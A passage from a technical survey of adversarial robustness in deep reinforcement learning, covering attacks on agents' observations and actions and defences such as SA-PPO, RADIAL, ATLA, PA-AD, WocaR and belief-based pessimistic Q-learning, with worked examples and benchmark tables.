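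This kind of training doesn't always cause a total collapse. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a Hopper policy trained in a similar way had a respectable clean return of 2,755. Its return under attack was only 291, however, while ordinary PPO scored 636 under the same set of attacks. Results on Atari games were similar. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that early attempts to mix attacked frames into the stored experience brought only limited gains.

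One cause was weak attackers. Many of them followed the gradient of the critic, the network that estimates values during training, so an inaccurate critic produced a weak attack. The policy then learned to withstand attacks that a competent attacker would never use.

### Keeping the action steady

Zhang and colleagues took a different route and penalised the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. The justification is a bound on how much return an attacker can take away:

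$$\max_{s}\bigl\{V_{\pi}(s)-\tilde V_{\pi}(s)\bigr\}\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde V_\pi$ is the value under the strongest attacker. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If no permitted false state changes the action probabilities much, the attacker can't do much harm.

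The bound depends on the constant $\alpha = 2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while no return can exceed 100. The bound is then useful only if every false reading shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The bound is a good reason to try the penalty, but it will rarely guarantee anything about a trained policy.

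The PPO version, SA-PPO, draws each action from a bell curve around an average action $\mu(s)$ with covariance $\Sigma$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{PPO}}+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

and a training round goes like this:

1. Run the policy with no attacker and store the states it visits.
2. For each stored state, search $B(s)$ for the false state that changes the average action most.
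3. Add the resulting penalty, weighted by $\kappa$, to the ordinary loss and update the network.

Plain gradient ascent can't start the search in step 2 because the penalty's gradient is zero at the true state. One solution is to add random noise to the gradient steps. The other is convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the change over all of $B(s)$ without searching. It takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for a normal pass through the network.

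SA-DQN applies the idea to deep Q-networks, which estimate a Q-value for each action and take the highest. If $a^*$ is the preferred action at the true state, the penalty is

$$\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}$$

It falls until $a^*$ leads every other action by a margin $c$ at every permitted false state, and then stops falling.

On a simulated humanoid, the method raised the return under attack from 884 to 6,074 and the return without attack from 5,271 to 6,624. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PGD with a budget of 1/255 per pixel lowered an ordinary deep Q-network's score from 21 to −21 but did not lower SA-DQN's. The convex relaxation proved that no attack within this budget could change any of SA-DQN's actions in the tested games.

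However, making a policy steadier can lower its clean return. SA-PPO's clean return on the two-legged HalfCheetah was 3,632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117. When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight $\kappa$ to 1.0 on Hopper, the clean return fell to 1,436, and none of the weights they tried gave as high a return under attack as their later method. A running robot sometimes has to react sharply to a small change in its position, and the penalty discourages that too.

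The cart from the first section shows that a policy can be robust without keeping its action steady. The policy that brakes fully at a reading of 8.3 metres survives any reading error up to 0.6 metres because it brakes early enough. Yet its action jumps from no braking to full braking at that point, so near the threshold it would incur the largest possible penalty.

### RADIAL and bounds on the network's output

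*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed RADIAL, which is more selective about which changes of action to penalise. RADIAL uses interval bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each network output over all attacks within the budget. These are calculated layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1-3x_2$ and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, the unit's output can move by at most 0.5. The bounds take little computation but are often wide, because the calculation treats all the inputs to a layer as if they could take their worst values together.

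For a deep Q-network, the full loss is $\kappa L_{\text{standard}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$, with

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{y}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\,\max\bigl(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ runs over the actions, bars mark the upper and lower limits, and $Q_{\text{diff}}$ is how much higher the Q-value of $a$ is than that of $y$ without an attack (zero if it isn't higher). Suppose going up has a Q-value of 10 and going down 6, and an attack can move each by 1.5. The lower limit for up is then 8.5 and the upper limit for down is 7.5. The ranges don't overlap, but the gap of 1 is less than the required margin of 2, so the penalty is $4\times1=4$. If down had a Q-value of 9.8, the ranges would overlap heavily, but the penalty would be only $0.2\times2.9=0.58$. Swapping two equally good actions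 does no damage, so RADIAL penalizes that case only lightly.

This version requires discrete actions. For PPO with continuous actions, RADIAL uses the ordinary loss but replaces each action's probability with the worst one the attacker could cause. This is the lowest possible probability if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse.

On the same hardware, RADIAL took 17 hours per Atari game, including the ordinary training that precedes it, and SA-DQN took 35. RADIAL was also more robust to perturbations larger than those used in training. Both methods trained with perturbations of 1/255, and under PGD at 3/255 RADIAL scored 39,560 in RoadRunner while SA-DQN scored 20,170. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) later built a training curriculum on RADIAL's loss.

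### ATLA and learned attackers

Smoothing the network addresses only part of the problem, because a policy can be vulnerable to false observations even when no neural network is involved. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 by computing a policy exactly for a small grid world and letting an attacker misreport the agent's position by one cell. Although the policy worked perfectly well when observations were accurate, the attacker could keep steering the agent into traps indefinitely.

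Their remedy, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses the co-training described in the previous section. Each round consists of one PPO update for the policy and one for the attacker. The attacker is a network that takes the true state as input and outputs a change to the observation. The algorithm clips this change to the budget.

This attacker was much stronger than previous ones. Against ordinary PPO on the four-legged Ant, the best earlier attack reduced the return to 268, which means the robot more or less stopped. The learned attacker made it run backwards, for a return of −872.

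The policy in ATLA also uses an LSTM, a recurrent network, to remember past observations. These are useful because a fixed attacker makes the environment partially observable to the policy. In the grid world, a controller with just eight memory states earned nearly the full reward under attack.

It is less clear how much of ATLA's success comes from the learned attacker. With an ordinary network, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO under the strongest attack on all four test tasks. Adding memory put it ahead on two of them, and adding both memory and the SA-PPO penalty put it ahead on all four, with a score of 3,765 on Ant against SA-PPO's 2,511. The comparison doesn't include a policy with memory and the penalty trained without the attacker, so the three contributions are hard to separate. Memory alone was no defence, since an ordinary LSTM policy scored −513 on Ant.

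### PA-AD and PA-ATLA

ATLA's attacker has to learn to output a value for every number in the observation, which is manageable for a robot with 11 sensor readings but not for images. For the 42-by-42 Pong images mentioned earlier, it would have to output 1,764 numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, noticed that most of this effort is wasted, because a false observation matters only by changing the policy's action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

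Their attacker, PA-AD, therefore splits the job in two. A "director" learns which change of behaviour would do the most damage in the long run, and an "actor", which learns nothing, works out how to cause it:

1. The director sees the true state and outputs a direction in policy space. This is one number per action, summing to zero, so that some actions become more likely at the expense of others.
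2. The actor uses the policy's gradients to search $B(s)$ for the false state that pushes the action probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The policy acts on the false state.
4. The director receives the negative of the reward and updates itself with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the policy is deterministic, the director chooses a target action for it. For continuous actions, the actor searches for the false state that brings the policy's action closest to that target.

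Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, paired with an actor that solves its search exactly, is the strongest possible attacker. Real actors only approximate the search, but PA-AD still had a large advantage on images. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, it reduced an ordinary deep Q-network's score to −21, while ATLA's attacker, trained for the same number of steps, left the score at 20.

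PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's original attacker with PA-AD. PA-AD needs the policy's weights, which a real attacker may not have but which are available during training. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), training a learned attacker alongside the policy doubles both the computation and the simulated experience needed.

### WocaR and the worst-case value

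Liang and colleagues wanted to account for the long-term effects of attacks, as a learned attacker does, without having to train one. Their example is a walk home with two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good when nobody attacks, and a smoothing penalty doesn't distinguish between them, but on the route near the bomb even a slight change of direction is fatal.

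Their method, WocaR, learns a second Q-function $\underline Q$ that estimates the return under the worst attack. Its target is

$$\underline Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ R(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the policy would take at some permitted false version of the next state. Suppose a false reading can make the policy go straight, with a worst-case value of 9, or turn left, with a value of 2. Turning right would be worth −50, but no reading within the budget causes it. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is $1+0.99\times2=2.98$. Near the bomb, the set includes the fatal step and the value is very low, so the policy learns to take the other route.

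Each training round has four steps:

1. Run the policy without an attacker and store what happens.
2. Compute bounds on the policy's output around each stored next state, and from these the set of actions an attacker could cause.
3. Update $\underline Q$ towards the target above.
4. Update the policy on the ordinary loss, a term that favours actions with a high $\underline Q$, and a steadiness penalty.

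Unlike SA-PPO's penalty, the steadiness penalty weights each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the paddle and low when it is far away. The policy is therefore penalized less for changing its action when the choice of action has little effect on the expected return.

The bounds in step 2 usually include some actions that no attack could cause, so in theory $\underline Q$ is a cautious estimate. WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of the four robot tasks and three quarters as many on Ant. On Atari games it took 18 hours to train, about the same as RADIAL. It was also more robust to strong attacks. Under PA-AD at 3/255, WocaR scored 754 in BankHeist, while RADIAL scored 508 and SA-DQN 489, although all three had scored very well under PGD.

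### The 2020–2022 methods on the same tasks

Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of policy on the same tasks with the same budgets. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the lowest return under any of their attacks, including ATLA's attacker and PA-AD. The ATLA row shows the version with memory and the steadiness penalty.

| Training | Hopper (budget 0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
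|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

These numbers reflect only the attacks available when they were measured. On Ant, the same SA-PPO policy scored 3,412 under the strongest attack of 2020, 2,511 under ATLA's stronger attacker and −1,296 under PA-AD, which was stronger still. There is little reason to think PA-AD is the strongest possible attack.

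PA-ATLA has the best return under attack on every task. On Hopper, it scored 2,521 against PA-AD, the attacker it had trained with, but only 1,529 against ATLA's attacker, its weakest result there, so it seems to have partly specialised against PA-AD. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR earned even more on Walker2d, with a return about 20 per cent higher than PA-ATLA's under the strongest attack. RADIAL is hard to compare with the others because Oikarinen and colleagues tested it on these robots with a single, weaker attack and trained it on Walker2d with a larger budget.

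All these methods also share one narrow definition of an attack, a small change to each number in the observation. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) changed the brightness, contrast and rotation of game images instead. Policies trained with RADIAL or the state-adversarial penalty were less robust to these changes than ordinary policies. This training may therefore make a policy less robust to fog or a tilted camera.

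### Adv-PPO for teams of robots

The ideas from this period are still in use, often in combination. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines them to train teams of robots that must reach their goals without blocking each other. Four robots move on an 8-by-8 grid, and each sees only the 5-by-5 window around itself. All four run the same network, so a false observation that causes an error in one robot can cause errors in the others, and one wrong move can block the whole team.

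The recipe, Adv-PPO, starts from an ordinary PPO policy and keeps a frozen copy of it as the source of attacks. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect episodes with no attacker.
2. In each update, replace about 30 per cent of the stored observations with versions that FGSM or PGD has computed against the frozen copy.
3. Add a steadiness penalty like SA-PPO's, with a five-step search for the worst false observation. Leave it out for the first 5 per cent of training and phase it in over the next 15 per cent, so that the policy can concentrate on the task first.
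4. Add a cheaper penalty for changing the action probabilities under random noise.
5. Every four rounds, test the policy under FGSM and PGD on separate maps, and keep the version that does best there.

Ahmed froze the attacker because, in co-training, when the attacks followed the current policy, the policy quickly became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. A frozen attacker goes out of date as the policy changes, but the penalty in step 3 partly makes up for this because its search runs against the current network.

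A second recipe fine-tunes the result with MACER, a method from image classification. MACER shows the policy several noisy copies of each observation and adds a term to the training objective that favors scoring the preferred action well above the others. The weight on this term has to be small, because the policy stopped exploring within a few rounds at weights of 0.30 or more. A weight of 0.05 helped.

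The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals, with 30 episodes for each of 21 attack settings. The settings include random sensor faults, FGSM and PGD.

| Training | No attack | Average over 21 attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER during further training | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER on a fixed set of recorded runs | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

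The gain in the last column is large, and the clean success rate barely moved, but the size of the gain depends on the attack. Ordinary PPO's 2.5 per cent comes from FGSM at a budget of 0.20. Under PGD at the same budget, with ten steps and the worst of five random starts, it still got 72.5 per cent of the robots home. PGD should be the stronger attack, so either the PGD attacker was poorly tuned or being better at changing a robot's action doesn't make an attack better at jamming the team. The full recipe got 82.5 per cent home under the same PGD attack, an advantage of only 10 percentage points. At a budget of 0.30 the advantage is larger, 75.8 against 42.5 per cent.

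None of the 21 settings uses an attacker that plans ahead, such as PA-AD. Given PA-AD's results against earlier defences, such an attacker would be the first thing to try. Ahmed also notes that nobody has yet tested the recipe on larger maps or teams.

### Dangerous states that training never visits

The policy in the bottom row of the table failed in a different way. Ahmed trained it to imitate the Adv-PPO policy on recorded runs, with the MACER term added. It had the largest certified radius, the usual measure of smoothness, at 0.207 compared with 0.141 for the successful recipe. It also matched its training data almost perfectly. Yet it was useless even without an attack, because its small deviations led it to states that did not appear in the recorded runs, and it had not learned what to do there.

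The same gap exists in milder form in most of the methods above. SA-PPO, RADIAL, WocaR and Adv-PPO all collect their experience with no attacker present, so they make the policy steady in the states that successful runs pass through. An attacker who causes even one wrong action can push the policy into a state that such runs never reach, where the penalty was never applied and the policy may not have learned to recover. WocaR does account for the consequences of wrong actions, but it estimates them from data in which the policy seldom took those actions, so its protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

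ATLA and PA-ATLA close this gap because their policies act on the false observations during training and learn from the results. This realism makes them resource-intensive, and recent work tries to reduce the resources needed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) replaces the alternation between training the policy and training the attacker with a virtual one, using off-policy learning, which reuses stored experience.

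*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) trains a policy normally, then adds an attacker for fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the policy acts on attacked observations, so it visits the states that its mistakes lead to. The learning target still uses the true state and the true next state, which a simulator can always supply, so the false observations don't corrupt the value estimates.

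This need not contradict ATLA, where using true states in place of false ones made the results worse. In that test the policy itself also trained on the true states, so it practised on readings it would not get under attack.

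## Acting well when the true state is uncertain

Under most of the defences in the previous section, the policy chooses each action from the latest reading alone. That limits what training can achieve, because the same false reading can come from several true states that need different actions. Earlier readings can often rule out some of those states.

The cart from the first section shows how much this can help. With a budget of 0.6 metres, a reading of 8.0 means the cart is between 7.4 and 8.6 metres. Suppose the reading half a second earlier was 7.8, which put the cart between 7.2 and 8.4. It has since rolled one metre, so it must now be between 8.2 and 9.4. Only positions between 8.2 and 8.6 fit both readings, so the uncertainty shrinks from 1.2 metres to 0.4.

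### How much history is worth

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of history by solving short games almost exactly. One was a 12-decision stretch of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The policy's expected return was 0.857 with no attacker. With an attacker, it was about 0.759 when neither side could use history and 0.817 when both could, so history recovered roughly 59 per cent of the loss. To get this result, the researchers had to make the starting position uncertain, because from a known start the policy could play a fixed list of moves without looking at the screen, and no false reading could hurt it.

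History can also help the attacker. In a two-step game from the same work, letting both sides use history lowers the policy's expected return from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker can choose its false reading to suit the policy's first move. Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that a policy with memory need not be the best from every starting state, a question that the 2020 work on the state-adversarial decision process had left open.

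For most tasks, exact solutions take too long to compute. Looking two decisions further ahead made the solver 20 to 30 times slower, so practical methods have to approximate.

### Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set of all the true states that fit the history, which they call the belief. If $M_t$ is the set before the reading $\tilde s_t$ arrives, each step goes as follows:

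1. Filter. Keep only the states that the attacker could have disguised as this reading: $M'_t = M_t \cap B(\tilde s_t)$.
2. Act. Take the action whose worst value over the set is highest: $a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M'_t} Q(m,a)$.
3. Propagate. Replace the set with every state that this action could lead to from a state in $M'_t$.

The true state always stays in the set if the attacker keeps to its budget and the transition model is correct.

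In a made-up example, an agent is in the bottom row of a grid with two rows of six cells, with gold above cell 4 and a bomb above cell 5. The reward is 10 for reaching the gold, −10 for reaching the bomb, and −1 for any other step, including staying put. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell to either side.

The first reading is 2, so the agent is in cell 1, 2 or 3. It moves right, which puts it in 2, 3 or 4. The next reading is 4, which could come from 3, 4 or 5, so only 3 and 4 fit both readings.

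| True cell | Up | Right | Left | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | −10 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Worst case over 3, 4 and 5 (latest reading only) | −10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Worst case over 3 and 4 (with history) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

An ordinary greedy policy treats the reading as correct and goes up, which would be fatal in cell 5. A policy that considers the worst case but has no memory stays where it is. An agent that uses its history can rule out cell 5, so going up is worth at least 9.

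Sun and Zheng use the same worst-case reasoning in training. The learning target is

$$y = R + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M'} Q(m,a')$$

where $M'$ is the filtered set at the next step. Suppose the agent's move right really took it from cell 3 to cell 4. Ignoring discounting, ordinary Q-learning would use a target of $-1+10=9$, because the best action in cell 4 is worth 10. The pessimistic target is $-1+9=8$.

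These updates may not converge. With discounting, a round of ordinary updates always brings two different sets of Q-values closer together, but Sun and Zheng give a small example in which a pessimistic round moves them further apart. They also prove a limit on how much the pessimism can reduce the return. This limit is proportional to the budget, but it includes the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,900 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it guarantees very little in practice.

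Listing every possible state is impossible in a large task, so for low-dimensional states Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses at the true state from past readings and actions. For images, they use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise, to produce four cleaned-up versions of the current frame without using history.

On a 10-by-10 map where reaching the gold earns 200, the first version scored 176 under PGD with a budget of 0.5, while an ordinary deep Q-network scored −53 and SA-DQN −100. It needed both of its parts to do this well. The worst-case rule alone scored −71, and the guess from history alone scored 45.7.

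In Pong, the image version scored 19.3 under PA-AD with a perturbation limit of 15/255 per pixel, at which SA-DQN and WocaR lost almost every point. The diffusion model accounted for nearly all of this performance, since it scored 18.8 without the worst-case rule. With this diffusion model, the agent ran at only 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster diffusion model raised the speed to 93 frames per second and scored 18.2 under the same attack.

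### Does the protection come from training or from the test-time rule?

Sun and Zheng's method changes both the learned Q-function and the rule that picks actions after training. If the training provides the robustness, one could deploy the policy with the greedy rule, which takes less compute. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng tested this in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Their training method, PB-GT, described at the end of the previous section, collects data under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from the ordinary greedy target. They tested the PB-GT Q-function and the pessimistic Q-function with both the greedy and the worst-case rule.

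The main experiment used a 5-by-5 grid and 500 random seeds. The reward is 10 for gold, -10 for a bomb and -1 for every other step, and a run ends after 1,000 steps. The attacker may report any neighbouring cell. The "worst" column below is each seed's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and no attack, averaged over the seeds. The last two columns come from a continuous version of the grid with a limit of 100 steps, where each policy faced an attacker trained against it. They cover five seeds, or ten for ordinary Q-learning.

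| Q-function and test-time rule | 5-by-5 grid, no attack | 5-by-5 grid, worst | Continuous grid, no attack | Continuous grid, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 7.4 | −969 | 4.1 | −18.1 |
| Pessimistic, greedy | −15.1 | −976 | 4.4 | −15.1 |
| PB-GT, greedy | 7.5 | −950 | 4.6 | −17.6 |
| Pessimistic, worst-case | −687 | −744 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| PB-GT, worst-case | −732 | −848 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

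Most of the protection comes from the test-time rule. On the 5-by-5 grid, switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule improved the worst return on 89.6 per cent of seeds for the pessimistic Q-function and 76.4 per cent for PB-GT's. Under the worst-case rule, pessimistic training improved it further on 65.4 per cent of seeds, but it gave no measurable gain on the continuous grid. PB-GT with the greedy rule did little better than ordinary Q-learning, so training on attacked observations was not enough on its own.

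The clearest evidence comes from CartPole, where a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. An ordinary Q-network with the greedy rule averaged 291 steps under random sensor noise and 300 under an attacker that tries 32 false readings at each step. With the worst-case rule and no further training, the same network averaged 500 under both. Pessimistic fine-tuning gave 484 and 459, so if anything the extra training slightly reduced performance. These averages cover only five seeds. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning never learned to topple the pole when the network used the worst-case rule without fine-tuning. This could mean that the defence was strong or that the attackers were weak, and the researchers rightly leave those runs out.

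Memory was essential here too. On the continuous grid, pessimistic training and testing without it scored −28.2 against a trained attacker, worse than ordinary Q-learning.

### Too much caution when nobody attacks

The 5-by-5 results are much weaker in absolute terms. A return of −744 means the agent usually wandered until it ran out of time. The pessimistic policy with the worst-case rule also scored −687 with no attacker, and on 268 of the 500 seeds the no-attacker condition was its worst. About 70 per cent of its unattacked runs reached the 1,000-step limit.

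The invented grid shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent starts in cell 4 and every reading is an accurate 4. The possible cells are 3, 4 and 5, so under the worst-case rule the agent stays put. It learns nothing by staying, so it stays forever. A false reading of 3 would help, because it would rule out cell 5 and make going up safe. Venkatesh and colleagues measured a similar effect, with an average of 3.64 possible cells in unattacked runs and 2.53 under attack.

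They suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map, but they haven't tested a larger one. The loss was mild on the continuous grid and absent on CartPole. In Sun and Zheng's Atari tests, the slower diffusion version scored 19.9 in unattacked Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary network.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the worst-case rule only when the set is large or the best two actions are close in value. But set size seems to be a poor trigger on this grid, because the sets were larger without an attack than with one.

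An attacker that can see the belief is also much more dangerous. The pessimistic policy averaged −159 against attackers trained without this information and −435 against attackers that had it. Sun and Zheng had left the design of such attackers as an open problem.

### What the method has to know

The worst-case rule made each decision 6.8 times slower on the 5-by-5 grid, 2.3 times slower on the continuous grid and 34 times slower on CartPole, where a decision took 1.14 milliseconds. CartPole has four state variables, and the search checked two values of each, or 16 combinations. The same search for a robot with 11 sensor readings would check 2,048 combinations, and each additional reading would double that number.

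The continuous experiments also relied on the simulator's exact equations of motion to keep the true state in the set, and such equations are rarely available for a real robot. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the equations with a learned recurrent belief on CartPole, the agent balanced the pole for only 132 steps without an attacker and 11 with one. Sun and Zheng's learned belief did work on their map, however.

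The protection also depends on the size of the error. In a two-seed test on CartPole's pole sensors, the worst-case rule lasted 500 steps at a budget of 0.05, 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

If a false reading is further from the true state than the agent assumes possible, the agent's set of possible states may no longer contain the true one. Suppose the agent in the invented grid is in cell 5 and knows only that it is in 3, 4 or 5. An attacker that can shift the reading by two cells reports 3. The agent rules out cell 5, concludes that going up is worth at least 9, goes up and hits the bomb.

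Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in image-based defences. Their attacker changes what an image shows, for example by removing a pedestrian, or feeds the policy a believable sequence of events that never happened. Checking observations against history can't expose such a sequence if it is consistent with itself. Against these sequences, the image version of Sun and Zheng's defence lost every point in Pong. In Freeway it scored 10.6, about half of what a policy gets by always moving forward. In a driving simulator it scored 4.8, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary network that wasn't under attack. DMBP, a defence that reconstructs the true image from past observations, did almost as badly in Pong and driving.

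### Recurrent policies

A recurrent policy learns its own summary of past observations instead of tracking an explicit set of possible states, so it needs no equations of motion and no search over that set. Schott and colleagues note that using a sequence of observations limits the harm from any single false one, and that a recurrent network can also detect changes in the environment's dynamics.

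The best evidence comes from the LSTM policies that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021. Each table cell gives the return under the strongest of their attacks.

| Training and network | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO, LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |

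As the previous section noted, memory alone did not protect policies, but it helped on all four robots when they were trained with a learned attacker. On CartPole, by contrast, the worst-case rule protected a network that had never trained under attack. The rule accounts for false readings using the stated budget and the equations of motion, whereas a recurrent policy has to learn to do so from attacked runs.

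A separate filter in front of the policy can also use memory. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) use an LSTM to detect abnormal readings and correct them before the policy acts. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone's encoder, the network that summarises its inputs, with information about the attack that is available only during training, then trains a second encoder for flight. Its policies learned about twice as fast as those trained with RARL, an older adversarial method, but learning speed doesn't measure how well they would resist a new attacker.

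It is unclear whether an explicit set or a recurrent policy protects better for the same effort. Neither Sun and Zheng nor Venkatesh and colleagues compared their methods with ATLA's recurrent policies.

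## Training against altered actions

In the previous two sections, the policy's commands always reached the motors intact. A worn gear or malicious software in a flight controller can alter the action that is carried out. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on the action often bypasses defences placed on perception, because the policy's inputs are accurate when it chooses an action.

### Takeovers and nudges

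In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proposed two models of the problem, and much of the later work builds on them. In both models, a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the attacker's budget.

In the probabilistic model, the attacker takes over completely, but only some of the time. At each step its action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$. If $\bar\pi$ is the attacker's rule for choosing actions, the executed action follows

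$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

In the noisy model, the attacker interferes at every step, but only partly. The executed action is a weighted average of the policy's action $a$ and the attacker's action $\bar a$:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

The cart's weak brake from the first section fits the noisy model. If 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking, an attacker with $\alpha=0.4$ that always chooses 0 turns a full-braking command into 0.6. In the probabilistic model with the same $\alpha$, the brake works fully on about 60 per cent of steps and not at all on the rest. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to sudden pushes and the noisy model to a constant force, such as extra weight.

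The size of $\alpha$ can change which plan is best. Suppose a robot can take a short path that pays 10 or a long path that pays 6. The short path has two steps beside a drop, where a takeover sends the robot over the edge and ends the run with a score of −100. The long path is safe whatever the attacker does. In the probabilistic model, the short path is worth

$$10(1-\alpha)^2-100\bigl[1-(1-\alpha)^2\bigr]=110(1-\alpha)^2-100$$

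At $\alpha=0.01$ this is about 7.8, so the policy should take the short path. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is −10.9, so the policy should take the long one. The two paths are equally good when $(1-\alpha)^2=106/110$, or $\alpha\approx0.018$. A policy trained at 0.1 therefore gives up 4 points on every run without an attack.

The noisy model gives a different result for the same paths. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, and the robot falls if its steering beside the drop is more than 0.05 from straight. At $\alpha=0.01$ the attacker can shift the steering by only 0.01, so the short path is worth the full 10. At $\alpha=0.1$ the attacker can shift it by 0.1, so a robot that steers straight always falls at the first risky step.

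### When a deterministic policy is enough

In the probabilistic model, some deterministic policy is always among the best. Each step executes either the policy's action or the attacker's, so the value of a state splits into two separate parts:

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_{\bar a}Q(s,\bar a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if $a$ is the action that actually runs. The attacker's choice at this step doesn't affect which $a$ is best, so the policy gains nothing by being unpredictable.

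In the noisy model, the policy's action is combined with the attacker's, and acting unpredictably can help the policy. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state task in which actions run from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the policy always plays 1, the attacker plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the policy instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the attacker can't predict the sign. Its most harmful action is then 0, which leaves an expected reward of 0.81.

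This advantage depends on the attacker choosing before it sees the result of the coin flip. Malicious software that reads a command before overwriting it would have that result, and the reward would return to 0.64.

### A takeover as a restricted environment attack

Suppose the policy chooses $a$ and the attacker would replace it with $\bar a$. In the probabilistic model, the probability of each next state is

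$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,T(s'\mid s,\bar a)$$

The policy would experience the same thing if its action always ran but the environment followed $T_\alpha$ instead of $T$. The rewards mix in the same way. The attacker therefore chooses a transition function from a permitted set when it chooses $\bar a$, as in the robust Markov decision process of the first section.

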